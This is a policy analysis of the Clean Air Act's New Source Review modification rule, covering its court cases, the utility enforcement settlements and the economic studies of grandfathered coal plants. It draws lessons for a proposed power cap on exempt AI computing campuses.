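| Routine maintenance exclusion (NSPS and NSR) | No fixed figure; cost is one factor among several | Routine work is not a modification | In force |
| Reconstruction (NSPS only) | New parts cost more than 50% of a comparable new unit | Unit must meet the standards for new ones, even if emissions don't rise | In force |
| 2003 replacement rule (NSR) | New parts cost up to 20% of replacing the unit | Replacement counts as routine, even if emissions rise | Struck down in 2006 |

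### An increase in what?

The statute refers to the "amount" of a pollutant but doesn't specify the period over which to measure it. EPA uses the maximum amount a boiler can emit in an hour for NSPS and tons per year for NSR.

For example, a boiler might emit 5,000 pounds of sulfur dioxide an hour. It breaks down often, so it runs for only 6,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year and emits 15,000 tons. The owner replaces the worn tubes, and the boiler now runs for 7,500 hours. Its hourly rate is the same, but its annual total rises to 18,750 tons. Emissions have not increased under the hourly test, but under the annual test they have risen by 3,750 tons, more than ninety times the 40-ton threshold.

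Gremillion (2019), a law review article on the two tests, points out that yearly emissions can rise even when the hourly rate falls. The table below adds that case and its opposite. In every case, the work is not routine and the owner makes no offsetting cuts elsewhere in the plant.

| What the owner does | Pounds per hour | Hours per year | Tons per year | Modification under NSPS? | Under NSR? |
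|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 | – | – |
| Runs longer, no work done | 5,000 | 7,500 | 18,750 | No | No |
| Replaces tubes, so can run longer | 5,000 | 7,500 | 18,750 | No | Yes |
| Same, and improves efficiency | 4,500 | 7,500 | 16,875 | No | Yes |
| Enlarges the boiler, runs it less | 5,500 | 5,000 | 13,750 | Yes | No |

Duke Energy's projects resembled the third row. The company had 30 coal-fired units at eight plants in North and South Carolina. Between 1988 and 2000 it replaced or redesigned 29 sets of steel boiler tubes so that the units would last longer and could run for more hours a day. The federal government sued in 2000, as part of the wave of enforcement that began in 1999, because Duke had not obtained NSR permits. The government conceded that none of the work had raised any unit's maximum hourly emissions rate, and argued only that the units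 would run for more hours.

Duke won in the lower courts. The trial judge thought that since EPA's regulations exclude longer operating hours from the definition of a change, a before-and-after comparison should hold the hours constant. The appeals court reached the same result for a different reason. It reasoned that Congress had used a single definition of modification for both programmes, so EPA had to interpret it the same way in both, and the NSPS regulations used an hourly rate.

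The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007, reproduced on FindLaw). The NSR regulations set thresholds in tons per year and required owners to calculate emissions from a unit's actual operating hours, which is inconsistent with an hourly test. The exclusion for longer hours means only that running a plant more is not in itself a change. If a physical change makes the longer hours possible, the extra emissions count. The Court also found that EPA could interpret one definition differently in two programmes with different aims. Justice Thomas disagreed on that point because Congress had explicitly linked the definitions.

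The hourly test can also be strict, since a badly decayed boiler is more likely to lose its exemption than a sound one. At Port Washington, EPA compared each unit's hourly emissions at the capacity it could still reach with its emissions at full capacity after the repairs. Two of the cracked units passed because company tests showed that they could still reach their design output. Unit 5 was shut, so any emissions would have been an increase. EPA later softened the test for utilities, which now compare the new hourly maximum with the highest rate the unit could have reached in the previous five years.

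Wisconsin Electric also offered to switch to lower-sulfur coal so that emissions would not rise with output. EPA refused to count the switch because its regulations require owners to hold fuel constant in the comparison, and the court agreed. In 1977 Congress had deliberately stopped owners of new plants from using cleaner coal instead of scrubbers, and the judges would not let the owner of a renovated plant do so either.

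A facility cap measured in megawatts would resemble the hourly test because it would limit how fast a campus can compute rather than how much it computes in a year. An owner who raised a campus's average draw from 60 to 80 percent of capacity would use a third more energy a year without exceeding the original capacity.

### Compared with what, and on whose forecast?

An owner needs an NSR permit before starting work, so someone has to predict what the plant will emit afterwards. At Port Washington, EPA took average emissions from 1983 and 1984 as the baseline, because the cracks had since forced the company to cut output. It then assumed that the renovated units would run around the clock all year, which they had never done. EPA justified this assumption with a regulation that used maximum potential emissions for units that had not yet begun normal operations.

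The Seventh Circuit set aside this part of EPA's decision as circular, because EPA had assumed that the plant was a modified unit in order to show that the project modified it. For the boiler above, EPA's method would give 21,900 tons a year after any repair (5,000 pounds times 8,760 hours), which is 6,900 tons over the baseline even if the boiler ran exactly as before. Under that method, almost any non-routine work on an old plant would have required a permit. Port Washington failed the NSPS test, and EPA had to redo its NSR calculation.

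EPA settled on a different comparison in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NSR)* (2002), a set of rule changes for all industries. The owner now compares a plant's past actual emissions with its projected actual emissions. For the baseline, a utility may choose any 24 consecutive months from the previous five years, and other industries may go back ten. The D.C. Circuit upheld the ten-year period in 2005.

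The choice of months can decide whether a repair needs a permit. If the example boiler ran for 7,500 hours a year early in the five-year period, before its tubes wore out, the owner can choose those months. The baseline is then 18,750 tons, and the repair causes no increase. A plant can therefore return to its old output without a permit if it deteriorated only recently, but not if it has been in poor condition for longer.

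The owner also makes the forecast, and may leave out emissions growth that the unit could already have handled and that is unrelated to the project. Under the eCFR's current text, a project that actually causes a significant increase is a major modification whatever the owner predicted. Regulators need records to detect such increases, but EPA requires detailed ones only when the forecast increase is at least half the threshold, which means at least 20 tons for sulfur dioxide. An owner who forecasts a 19-ton increase may face lighter record-keeping under a state's programme for smaller changes, or in some cases none.

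The 2002 rules also let owners avoid project-by-project forecasting by accepting a plantwide applicability limitation, or plantwide limit. This ceiling on a site's yearly emissions of one pollutant is generally set at the baseline plus the significance threshold and lasts ten years. As long as emissions stay below the ceiling, the owner may change any equipment without a new review.

If the example boiler were the only source of sulfur dioxide on its site, the plantwide limit would be 15,040 tons a year. The owner could replace the tubes, or the whole boiler, without NSR. But emitting 5,000 pounds an hour, the boiler could run for only 6,016 hours a year, sixteen more than before. To reach 7,500 hours, the owner would have to cut the hourly rate by about a fifth. The limit makes it unnecessary to decide which repairs are routine, but it requires permanent emissions monitoring and leaves the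 owner less room to respond when demand grows. It also lets the owner keep emitting at the plant's historical level, which favors plants that were dirty to begin with.

### Counting cuts in advance

The main recent dispute is about Step One of the netting calculation. For years EPA's policy was to count only a project's emissions increases in Step One and leave decreases for Step Two, which has stricter conditions. The agency proposed counting both in Step One in 2006 but dropped the proposal in 2009. Scott Pruitt, who ran EPA under President Trump, revived the approach in a 2018 memorandum under the name "project emissions accounting", and EPA made it a formal rule in 2020.

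*Good News on New Source Review* (2026), a note by the environmental consultancy ALL4, gives the simplest use of project emissions accounting. When a factory replaces coal-burning equipment with gas-burning equipment, the owner subtracts the old equipment's emissions at the outset and may never reach Step Two.

The objection is that owners can choose which changes to group into a project so that the reported increase stays below the threshold. The D.C. Circuit's 2026 opinion describes a plant with a 40-ton threshold that makes three changes, one adding 30 tons, another adding 60 and a third cutting 25. Without project emissions accounting, the 60-ton change goes to Step Two. With it, the owner can combine that change with the 25-ton cut and report an increase of 35 tons. The 30-ton change is below the threshold by itself. Neither project then needs closer review, although the plant's emissions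 have risen by 65 tons.

Emissions cuts used to offset an increase can also come after it. At its Cumberland coal plant, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, has been building two gas turbines without an NSR permit, relying on cuts that will come when it retires other units. Until then, it can run the old and new units together. Under Step Two, those cuts would not have counted because the emissions increase comes first.

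The Biden administration proposed tighter rules in May 2024, including a clearer definition of a project. The Trump administration withdrew them in July 2025. EPA (2025) said it did so because the case for the changes was too weak and they could burden companies and state agencies unnecessarily. It also said it had not seen owners improperly splitting or combining projects in earlier permit decisions. *Everything Old is New Again* (2025), by the law firm Williams Mullen, welcomed the withdrawal as freeing industry from restrictions that, in the firm's view, EPA had no authority to impose.

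The withdrawal allowed a long-stalled lawsuit against the 2020 rule to proceed. On 28 July 2026 a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel upheld the rule. The panel reasoned mainly that a project which does not raise emissions overall cannot raise the emissions of the plant it belongs to. The judges relied on what they took to be the best reading of the Act, not on Chevron deference, which no longer existed.

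The judges were less comfortable about timing. EPA has set no limit on how long after an emissions increase a promised cut may come. The court acknowledged that particular projects might violate the requirement that the two be roughly simultaneous, but left that question for a future case. On bundling, the judges relied on EPA's guidance that the parts of a project must be "substantially related". That guidance does not bind the states, so the rule's effect will depend on how closely permit offices examine what owners include in a project. *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy*, by E&E News, reports that industry had long complained that the permit rules made upgrades too expensive, while environmental groups regard the new accounting as a loophole for large polluters.

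EPA (2026) also proposed in May to redefine "begin actual construction", the point an owner may not pass without a permit, and the agency's 2026 agenda included a final version. A looser definition would let owners build more of a project while waiting for the permit but would not change what counts as a modification.

### Restarting an idle plant

A plant restarted after years of disuse may count as a new source, a modified one or the same old source. From the late 1970s, EPA applied its reactivation policy, under which it presumed that a plant idle for two years or more had closed permanently, so restarting it counted as building a new one. The owner could rebut this by showing that it had intended all along to reopen the plant. EPA considered the reason for the shutdown, what the owner had said at the time, whether anyone had maintained the equipment, and how much a restart would cost.

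A dispute over an oil refinery on St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, undid the policy. In 2020 EPA decided not to apply the policy there and issued the refinery a permit with a plantwide limit. The next administration withdrew that permit in 2021, and in 2022 EPA told the refinery's new owners that they needed an NSR permit to restart. The owners sued. In *Port Hamilton* (2023) the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the Act requires these permits for construction and modification, and that resuming operation is neither.

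Lee Zeldin, the head of EPA, ended the policy nationwide in September 2025. In *New Source Review Program "Reactivation Policy"* (2025), he told the agency's regional offices that restarting a plant would no longer by itself require a permit or count as a change in the method of operation. Physical changes needed to get the plant running can still be a major modification, and states may keep stricter rules.

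This is a natural reading of a statute that regulates building work, but it makes an exemption very durable. An owner can mothball an old plant, wait for electricity prices to rise, and reopen it with the exemption intact. The drafters of a facility cap could avoid this by ending a campus's exemption after a fixed period out of use. EPA tried to reach a similar result through policy, without support in the statute's text, and eventually lost.

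### The complaint of vagueness

Companies have long said they cannot tell in advance which work will end their exemption. *Evaluating the Modification of Power Plants*, a law review article, calls the court decisions a "minefield" because each deals with a different part of the definition. Duke complained that EPA was "retroactively targeting twenty years of accepted practice", and the Supreme Court left that claim for the lower courts.

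The government made an economic argument for the 20 percent rule. An owner who is unsure whether a repair is routine may postpone it, install an inferior part, or limit production. Some of the repairs that owners avoid would have made the plant safer or more efficient, and EPA would have approved many of them if asked. A more efficient boiler burns less coal for the same electricity, so the modification rule, which is meant to reduce pollution, can increase it by discouraging such repairs.

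One reply is that owners can ask EPA in advance whether a change would end their exemption. Wisconsin Electric's plans reached EPA through the state, and the agency gave its preliminary answer in September 1988, after six months of discussions. An owner can wait that long for a four-year renovation, but not to repair a boiler tube that bursts in August. A better reply is that an owner who does not intend to pollute more can get certainty by accepting an enforceable limit. EPA offered Wisconsin Electric limits on its production and hours, and since 2002 owners have been able to accept a plantwide emissions limit, which does much the same for a whole site.

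The Seventh Circuit recognised that a utility may have honest reasons to refuse, because it cannot be sure how much electricity its customers will need. But a utility that refuses for this reason wants to keep the option of emitting more, which is what the definition of modification exists to regulate. The complaint is strongest for modest repairs whose effect on running hours is hard to predict, and weak for projects like Port Washington, where the company had written that it was extending the plant's life.

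## How plant owners responded when the modification rule was enforced

For about two decades, an owner risked little by calling a doubtful project routine, because EPA seldom enforced the modification rule against power plants. *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov 2007) counts the Port Washington dispute as the only prominent case before 1998. Wisconsin Electric lost on the performance standard, so the paper overstates the result when it describes the ruling as strongly favoring industry. But the ruling did lead EPA to adopt a more lenient emissions forecast for utilities in 1992, and other owners had little reason to worry.

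### The 1999 lawsuits

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Air Pollution* (2012), EPA began checking older coal-fired units for unpermitted modifications in 1996. That July, EPA also promised industry a reform that would reduce the number of changes needing review.

EPA's investigators have relied partly on emissions data to find possible violators. A sudden fall in a unit's emissions followed by a sharp rise may mean that the owner shut the unit down to install new equipment. EPA can then demand the owner's cost records for large projects, and collecting and reviewing them can take more than a year.

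Utilities could see in 1998 that enforcement was coming. EPA complained in a public notice that plant changes were "not being reported to permitting agencies". In October a trade newsletter reported that the agency had asked boiler manufacturers about every coal-fired unit over 25 megawatts built since 1930. On 3 November 1999 the Department of Justice sued seven utilities over 24 plants, and the government issued an administrative order against the Tennessee Valley Authority that named seven more plants. Further lawsuits in 2000 brought the total to 46 plants. Some of the alleged violations dated to 1979. Owners faced fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, and those who lost might have to install scrubbers or close the plant.

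The companies said they were stunned. According to *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, they objected that replacing steam tubes or turbine blades had never before counted as a major modification, while EPA insisted that it was applying the same rule as always. Regulators had been silent on the matter for twenty years, which gave the companies some grounds for complaint. But the companies could have asked whether the rule covered their projects, and officials told GAO that many owners avoid asking because they might have to install expensive controls.

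### Ohio Edison's Sammis plant

The W.H. Sammis plant in Stratton, Ohio, had seven coal-fired units and was one of the country's largest sources of air pollution. The government and three downwind states, New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, sued its owner, Ohio Edison, in November 1999. The case covered eleven projects the company carried out between 1984 and 1998, according to the lawyers Friedland and McAfee (2003). They described the case as the first of the utility cases to reach a decision on liability.

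After a four-week trial, a federal court ruled in August 2003 that all eleven projects were major modifications. ELR's *United States v. Ohio Edison Co* (2003), a summary of the ruling, notes that the company did the work without first calculating what the plant would emit. A second trial was to decide the remedy, but the parties settled in March 2005.

Under the settlement, Ohio Edison had to install pollution controls on all seven units by 2011. The two largest, which produced over half of the plant's emissions, would get scrubbers to remove at least 95 percent of the sulfur dioxide and selective catalytic reduction to remove at least 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Announces Settlement of Landmark Clean Air Act Case Against Ohio Edison* (2005) put the total cost at about $1.1 billion, including work at three other plants outside the lawsuit.

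The settlement also capped emissions from the whole Sammis plant. According to EPA's *Ohio Edison Company, W.H. Sammis Power Station, Clean Air Act* (2009), sulfur dioxide had to fall from 164,400 tons in 2003 to 29,900 tons a year by 2012, a cut of 82 percent, and nitrogen oxides from 40,430 tons to 11,863, a cut of 71 percent.

Ohio Edison also had to surrender surplus sulfur dioxide allowances. Under a national trading programme that Congress created in 1990, plants need allowances to cover their emissions and may sell the ones they don't use. If Ohio Edison had sold its surplus, other plants could have emitted much of the sulfur dioxide that Sammis had cut.

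EPA's summary lists no closures. In 2009 the parties changed the terms for Burger, one of the other plants, to let Ohio Edison convert it to burn wood and crop waste with no more than 20 percent coal. GAO reports that the enforcement campaign led some owners elsewhere to retire units.

The civil penalty was $8.5 million, and the company had to spend another $25 million on wind power and other environmental measures. Both sums were small compared with the $1.1 billion cost of the controls. At 5 percent interest, postponing that spending by one year is worth $55 million, and the final emission ceilings took effect 28 years after the first of the eleven projects. An owner who had foreseen all of this in 1984 could still have saved money by not applying for permits.

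### The settlements as a whole

Almost all of the early cases settled, and EPA kept bringing new ones. By 2012 it had reached 22 settlements covering 263 generating units. The table shows GAO's figures for five of these settlements. The emission cuts are projections.

| Company | Year | Units | Cost of controls ($ million) | Civil penalty ($ million) | Sulfur dioxide cut (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
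| Tampa Electric | 2000 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 70,000 |
| Wisconsin Electric | 2003 | 23 | 600 | 3.2 | 72,300 |
| Ohio Edison | 2005 | 29 | 1,100 | 8.5 | 171,500 |
| American Electric Power | 2007 | 46 | 4,600 | 15 | 654,000 |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | 2011 | 59 | 4,000 | 10 | 225,757 |
| All 22 settlements | 2000–2011 | 263 | 12,777 | 80 | 1,837,632 |

The total cut of 1.8 million tons equals about a ninth of what coal-fired generation emitted in 1990. Some of it might have happened without the settlements, since EPA was writing other rules that would eventually have pushed owners to install controls. But the settlements set binding deadlines for particular plants, while the other rules were repeatedly delayed. The penalties came to 0.6 percent of the cost of the controls.

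The campaign was slow, with settlements taking seven years on average, according to GAO. It also lost momentum when the administration changed. In 2003, the year of the Sammis ruling, EPA issued a rule treating replacements worth up to 20 percent of a unit as routine. At least one court then sided with a utility partly because the new rule would have allowed its work, although the D.C. Circuit later struck the rule down. A former official told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that by fiscal year 2019 EPA regarded the campaign as almost complete and planned only to finish open cases and monitor settlements.

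### Cutting emissions before the lawsuits

The industry knew by late 1998 that lawsuits were likely but did not know which plants EPA would choose. Keohane and colleagues used that period to test whether owners changed their behaviour under the threat of a lawsuit.

They first estimated how likely each plant was to be sued, using a sample of 249 coal plants with at least one unit built before 1971. The government sued 44 of them. The risk was higher for plants that were older, had large past increases in emissions, or had spent heavily on equipment other than pollution controls. It was also higher for plants with large parent companies, perhaps because EPA wanted cases that other owners would notice. The damage that a ton of a plant's pollution did to people downwind had no detectable effect on the risk.

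Keohane and colleagues then tracked monthly sulfur dioxide emissions from 1996 to 2000 at the oldest and dirtiest of these plants. The trading programme had covered this group since 1995, so its other obligations were fairly stable. The researchers compared each plant's emissions from October 1998 onwards with its earlier emissions, adjusting for how much electricity it generated and for changes that affected all plants in the same month.

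Before any lawsuit, a plant whose risk of being sued was 28 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) cut its emissions by about 10 percent more. For a plant almost certain to be sued, the estimated cut was a third. But the median risk was only 7 percent, so the typical plant cut very little. Once the government had sued, emissions at the plants it named were on average 18 percent below their level before October 1998. When Keohane and colleagues assumed instead that the threat had begun in 1997 or at the start of 1998, the effect disappeared, as expected if the later threat caused the cuts.

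Owners made these cuts partly by buying coal with less sulfur, and probably also by running the plants less. Neither measure required a scrubber, and an owner could reverse both within months. The measures also did not address the government's legal complaint, which was about construction work the owners had finished years earlier.

Even so, the cuts may have helped plants avoid lawsuits. Plants whose emissions rose in the year after October 1998 were more likely to be sued than similar plants whose emissions fell. This is the least secure of the findings, because it appears only after a statistical correction for the most threatened plants having made the largest cuts. The correction assumes that local electricity demand influenced EPA's choice of targets only through emissions.

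### Investment and efficiency

Utilities predicted that stricter enforcement would lead owners to put off repairs, making their plants less efficient. The National Coal Council, which advises the federal government on coal, called NSR "the greatest current barrier to increased efficiency at existing units".

Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found that stricter enforcement of the modification rule reduced capital investment at plants vulnerable to it but had no discernible effect on their other inputs or their emissions.

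In the 2006 draft of *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram compared plants with and without scrubbers before, during and after the years of strict enforcement, which they dated from 1998 to 2002. They chose this comparison because owners who had already paid for a scrubber, the most expensive control, had little to fear from NSR. The investment data covered 329 coal plants from 1988 to 2004.

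The draft's investment result is fragile. Four of the five versions of the main comparison showed no clear change in capital (the accumulated value of a plant's land, buildings and machinery) at plants without scrubbers. In the fifth, capital at these plants fell by 6.1 percent relative to plants with scrubbers. That version excluded plants that had joined the trading programme early and adjusted for output differently. A separate year-by-year comparison of the same group found a gap of about 5 percent in 1998 and 13 percent in 2000. The gap had closed by 2002, when the Bush administration was signalling that it would relax the rule.

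The comparison group is also imperfect. Plants with scrubbers averaged 23 years old and the others 37, so their need for new equipment probably differed. The draft adjusts for age and size, but this can't fully correct for such a wide age gap.

The evidence on fuel is stronger. Hourly records of nearly 900 generating units rule out an efficiency loss of even 1 percent at the vulnerable units during the enforcement years. Spending on operations and maintenance did not change consistently either. The industry may have exaggerated, or five years may have been too short for postponed investment to affect fuel use before the rules loosened and owners caught up.

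Bushnell and Wolfram's finding of no effect on emissions does not necessarily contradict Keohane and colleagues, because the two studies looked at different groups of plants. Keohane and colleagues followed the dirtiest plants and found large cuts only where the risk of a lawsuit was high. Bushnell and Wolfram measured an average over a much wider range of plants, most of which faced a low risk, and that average could stay flat even if a few owners reacted sharply.

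### What investors thought lax enforcement was worth

Lange and Linn (2008), in *Bush v. Gore and the effect of New Source Review*, studied the question using utilities' share prices. Before the 2000 presidential election, investors expected George W. Bush to interpret NSR more narrowly than Al Gore would. Share prices reflect expected profits, so their movements as the election result became clear should show what the difference in policy was worth.

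Lange and Linn estimate that the average boiler was worth $38 million more under Bush. They also calculate that owners would run the boilers more over their remaining lives, and that this extra generation would release 980 million more tons of carbon dioxide, 19 million more of sulfur dioxide and 5.9 million more of nitrogen oxides than generating the same electricity from natural gas.

The $38 million is well below the cost of complying. GAO later estimated that selective catalytic reduction alone cost $108 million to $129 million for a typical coal unit, and a scrubber would add to that. So investors apparently saw enforcement under Gore as a risk rather than a certainty, or expected owners to find cheaper alternatives. The $38 million estimate also depends on separating the effect of NSR from the election's other implications for coal, such as possible limits on carbon dioxide. The emissions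 figures are a forecast made under those expectations, and later court rulings and pollution rules changed the outlook for many of the same boilers.

### The dilemma

A single project can both improve an old plant and prolong its life, so a regulator cannot allow the improvement without also allowing the longer life. In 2000 Detroit Edison proposed to replace failing blades in two steam turbines with a newer design, which would make the units more reliable and let them generate the same electricity with less fuel. EPA's regional office ruled that this was a major modification. To comply, the company eventually agreed to limit the plant's output to its level before the overhaul. Critics said such rulings discourage owners from attempting useful upgrades.

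Some evidence for this comes from outside the power industry. The 2006 draft cites a study by List, Millimet and McHone of plants in New York State in the 1980s. In areas with dirty air, where permits were more demanding, owners were less likely to modify their plants but not much more likely to close them. The rule apparently led owners to keep old equipment rather than replace it with something cleaner.

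A lax rule creates the opposite problem by permitting the piecemeal renewal that the judges in the Port Washington case rejected. Ohio Edison completed 11 projects in 14 years at one plant before anyone sued.

The evidence from coal plants suggests that lax enforcement did more damage than strict enforcement. Strict enforcement may have reduced investment by several percent for a few years, with no measurable loss of fuel efficiency. Under lax enforcement, the Sammis plant alone was still emitting over 130,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year more than the level its owner later agreed to. This does not mean every strict ruling was sensible. In the Detroit Edison case, a limit on output addressed the real concern, that the plant would run more and pollute more, while letting the company keep its new blades.

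The tradeoff between forbidding and allowing upgrades could differ for AI campuses, because the computing that a megawatt supports has been growing about 40 percent a year, while turbine blades improve slowly. Forbidding upgrades would therefore hurt an exempt campus far more than it hurt a coal plant, and allowing them freely would let the campus's computing grow far more.

### The missing records

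EPA could not apply the rule consistently because it did not know what owners were doing. In 2012 GAO found that there was no complete national record of which power plant units had obtained NSR permits. State and local agencies issued most of the permits and kept their own files in different formats. EPA's central database, designed for comparing control technologies, held about half of the permits. Of the four EPA regional offices that GAO examined, one had no tracking system.

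The bigger gap concerned plants without permits. Owners decide for themselves whether a project needs a permit. EPA officials told GAO that most conclude it does not, because the work is routine or emission cuts elsewhere offset the increase. Owners generally don't have to tell anyone, and if they forecast only a small increase, they may not have to keep detailed records either. GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2003) had urged EPA to make companies keep data on such decisions, but EPA took no position.

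Ordinary inspections did not reliably expose violations of the modification rule. State inspectors check whether a plant is meeting the terms of its existing operating permit, and an inspector visiting a plant can't easily tell a major modification from a routine repair. To build a case, EPA had to reconstruct years of construction work and emissions from the company's own files.

By 2012, EPA had investigated 831 units, equal to about 81 percent of the coal-fired units then operating, and alleged violations at 467 of those it investigated, or 56 percent. Courts sometimes disagreed with the agency, and EPA had started with older and larger units, where violations were probably more common. Even after a large discount for both, owners had broken the modification rule at perhaps a third or more of units, so it was not working as a permit requirement.

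GAO recommended that EPA consider a central source of permit data. EPA objected that a list of plants with permits would not identify the plants that should have applied for one, because the facts that reveal a violation are in the owners' private files. This is largely right about enforcement, although GAO replied that knowing who had complied would at least narrow the search. GAO had the better case on judging whether the programme worked, because no one can add up the permits' effects without first counting the permits. EPA kept its existing system, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented after an update from the agency in 2016.

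### What to record from the first day

Judging by its own objection, EPA lacked a record of each exempt plant's starting condition and of every later change. A regulator of exempt AI campuses would need both from the day the facility cap took effect, because owners have little reason to preserve evidence of how small their campuses used to be.

The starting record should list each exempt campus's buildings, their owners and operators, the metered IT power and total facility power, and the number and model of installed accelerators. The regulator should record both power and chips, whichever one the cap limits, because new accelerators can multiply a campus's computing capacity while its power stays the same. The owner should also state in writing when it expects to retire the equipment, so that the regulator can tell life extension from ordinary upkeep. To do this at Port Washington, EPA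 relied on dates the owner happened to have set.

After that, the owner should report every replacement of accelerators, power equipment or network links in advance, even those it considers routine. A short notice would usually be enough. The regulator could still permit most upgrades, but it would be hard for an owner to rebuild a campus unnoticed.

Power metering should be continuous. Coal plant owners cut emissions when they expected lawsuits, and an AI campus operator could cut its power use much faster if it knew an inspector was coming. The other records should also be collected promptly. EPA could still investigate a 1984 boiler project in the late 1990s because the boiler was still there, but if a case against an AI campus took seven years, the owner might well have replaced the disputed accelerators before it ended.

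## New source bias: why exempt plants ran longer

New source bias is the advantage that stricter rules for new plants give to old ones, which encourages owners to keep old plants open longer and run them harder. Economists have predicted this effect since the early 1980s. It has been hard to measure because the exempt boilers are also the oldest, and old boilers differ from new ones in many ways unrelated to the Clean Air Act.

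### When an owner replaces a plant

Suppose an owner finished paying for a coal plant long ago. Closing it would not bring the construction money back, so the owner considers only the cost of fuel, staff and repairs. Say this is $35 per megawatt-hour and rises by $1 a year as the plant wears out. (All the numbers here are invented.) A new plant costs $45 per megawatt-hour without pollution controls and $55 with them. Those figures include construction, because the owner can still choose not to build.

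The owner replaces the old plant once it costs more than a new one. That happens in year 10 if no plant needs controls, and in year 20 if only new plants need them. If old plants also need them, at the same $10, the old plant's cost starts at $45 and replacement returns to year 10.

The table also includes emissions, assuming that without controls the old plant emits 50 pounds of sulfur dioxide per megawatt-hour and a new one emits 45 because it burns less coal, and that controls cut either rate to 5.

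| Who must install controls | Replacement | Pounds per MWh, years 0–10 | Years 10–20 | After year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Year 10 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| New plants only | Year 20 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| All plants | Year 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Critics of grandfathering make two claims, which the table shows separately. The first is that exempting old plants causes more pollution than treating all plants alike. In the example, this is true for twenty years, by 45 pounds per megawatt-hour. The second is that a rule with an exemption can be worse than no rule at all. This is true only from year 10 to year 20, and by only 5 pounds, so the clean new plant offsets the extra pollution before year 22. The second problem would be much bigger if new plants were far cleaner than old ones even without controls. It would also last longer under a stricter rule. If controls raised the new plant's cost to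 $60, the owner would wait until year 25 to replace the old one.

Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, a review of research on such rules, derives the delay from a standard model of investment. A competitive firm keeps buying machines until the last one only just earns back its price M over its life of T years:

∫₀ᵀ [R − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt = M

R is the machine's yearly net revenue before maintenance, C(t) is the yearly cost of maintaining it at age t, and r is the interest rate. The owner scraps the machine at age T, when maintenance uses up all the revenue, so C(T) = R. A rule that raises M makes new machines unprofitable until R rises too, which for power plants means a higher electricity price. Owners of old machines also earn the higher R, so they can afford more maintenance and keep their machines longer.

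The invented example exaggerates by treating the old plant's controls as a yearly charge that stops when the plant closes. Most of a scrubber's cost is construction. If construction accounts for $7 of the $10, an owner who has already built the scrubber counts only the remaining $3 and keeps the old plant until year 17. A rule that forced old plants to install scrubbers might therefore clean them up without closing many of them.

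*Grandfathering and Environmental Comparability* (1998), by the energy consultancy Synapse, estimated that holding every US coal plant to standards comparable to those for new plants would cut sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions by roughly 75 percent but would not cause many existing units to retire. The exemption was saving the owners of existing plants about $9 billion a year in control costs.

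### Three ways an exemption adds pollution

Later retirement is the best-known effect of the exemption. Bialek and colleagues cite an admission from the Duke Energy case that by the late 1980s some of the company's exempt plants had deteriorated so much that they were often or always out of service. An owner would normally have scrapped plants in that state. Duke rebuilt them at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit, though inflation over the intervening decades explains part of the difference.

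An exemption also affects how many hours a plant runs. Utilities and grid operators generally call on the plants with the lowest running costs first, regardless of what they cost to build. Suppose a new boiler costs $22 per megawatt-hour to run, an old one costs $24, and a scrubber adds $4. The new boiler would run first without a scrubber, but adding one raises its cost to $26, so the exempt old boiler runs first instead. Stavins cites a 1993 study by Stanton, which found that when demand was low, utilities cut output from their new, scrubbed units and kept older plants at full capacity.

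Exempt boilers also emit more per hour of operation. In the 2022 draft of Bialek and colleagues' study, exempt boilers averaged 1.03 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu from 1997 onwards, against 0.35 for regulated ones. Bialek and colleagues told a 2023 seminar that, after they adjusted for other differences, the exemption had roughly doubled the rate. Many owners had never installed pollution controls. The National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006) lists 432 large coal boilers, 56 percent of the total, that in 2004 had no sulfur dioxide control and none of the nitrogen oxide controls it counted.

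The draft combines the three effects in one formula:

Extra emissions = (extra hours per boiler × exempt boilers + extra boilers × hours per boiler) × (exempt rate − regulated rate) + total exempt hours × increase in the exempt rate

The formula assumes that coal plants generate the same total electricity with or without the exemption, so an extra hour at an exempt boiler replaces an hour at a regulated one. Only the difference between their emission rates counts. Bialek and colleagues expect this assumption to understate the effect, because without the exemption coal would have been more expensive and would probably have lost business to other fuels.

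In another invented example, 100 exempt boilers each run 6,000 hours a year and emit 2 tons an hour, while a regulated boiler emits half a ton. If the exemption leads each exempt boiler to run 1,000 more hours a year in place of a regulated one, emissions rise by 150,000 tons. If 10 of the exempt boilers would otherwise have closed and been replaced by regulated ones, that adds 90,000 tons. If the exempt boilers would have emitted only 1 ton an hour without the exemption, the higher rate adds 600,000 tons, which is 2.5 times the other two effects combined.

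The difference between running dirtier and running longer matters for judging Congress, because an exemption allows only the first by design. Legislators who spare old plants from installing scrubbers know that those plants will emit more sulfur dioxide while they last. The unintended effects, which economists call bias, are that the plants retire later and run for more hours.

### The early studies

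According to Stavins, Maloney and Brady's *Capital Turnover and Marketable Pollution Rights* (1988) found less investment in new power plants where air quality regulation was stricter, both over time and between places, and concluded that the delay in retiring old plants had held back environmental improvement. The paper measured strictness by how much a state's air quality agency spent. This is a weak measure, since a state with many old, dirty plants might spend more on regulators for that reason.

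Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) confirmed half of this result with different data. They estimated that environmental regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983, but they mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions. Stavins suggests this is because coal plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so a somewhat older plant was not necessarily dirtier. The gap between 50 and 45 pounds in the invented example may have been close to zero in practice.

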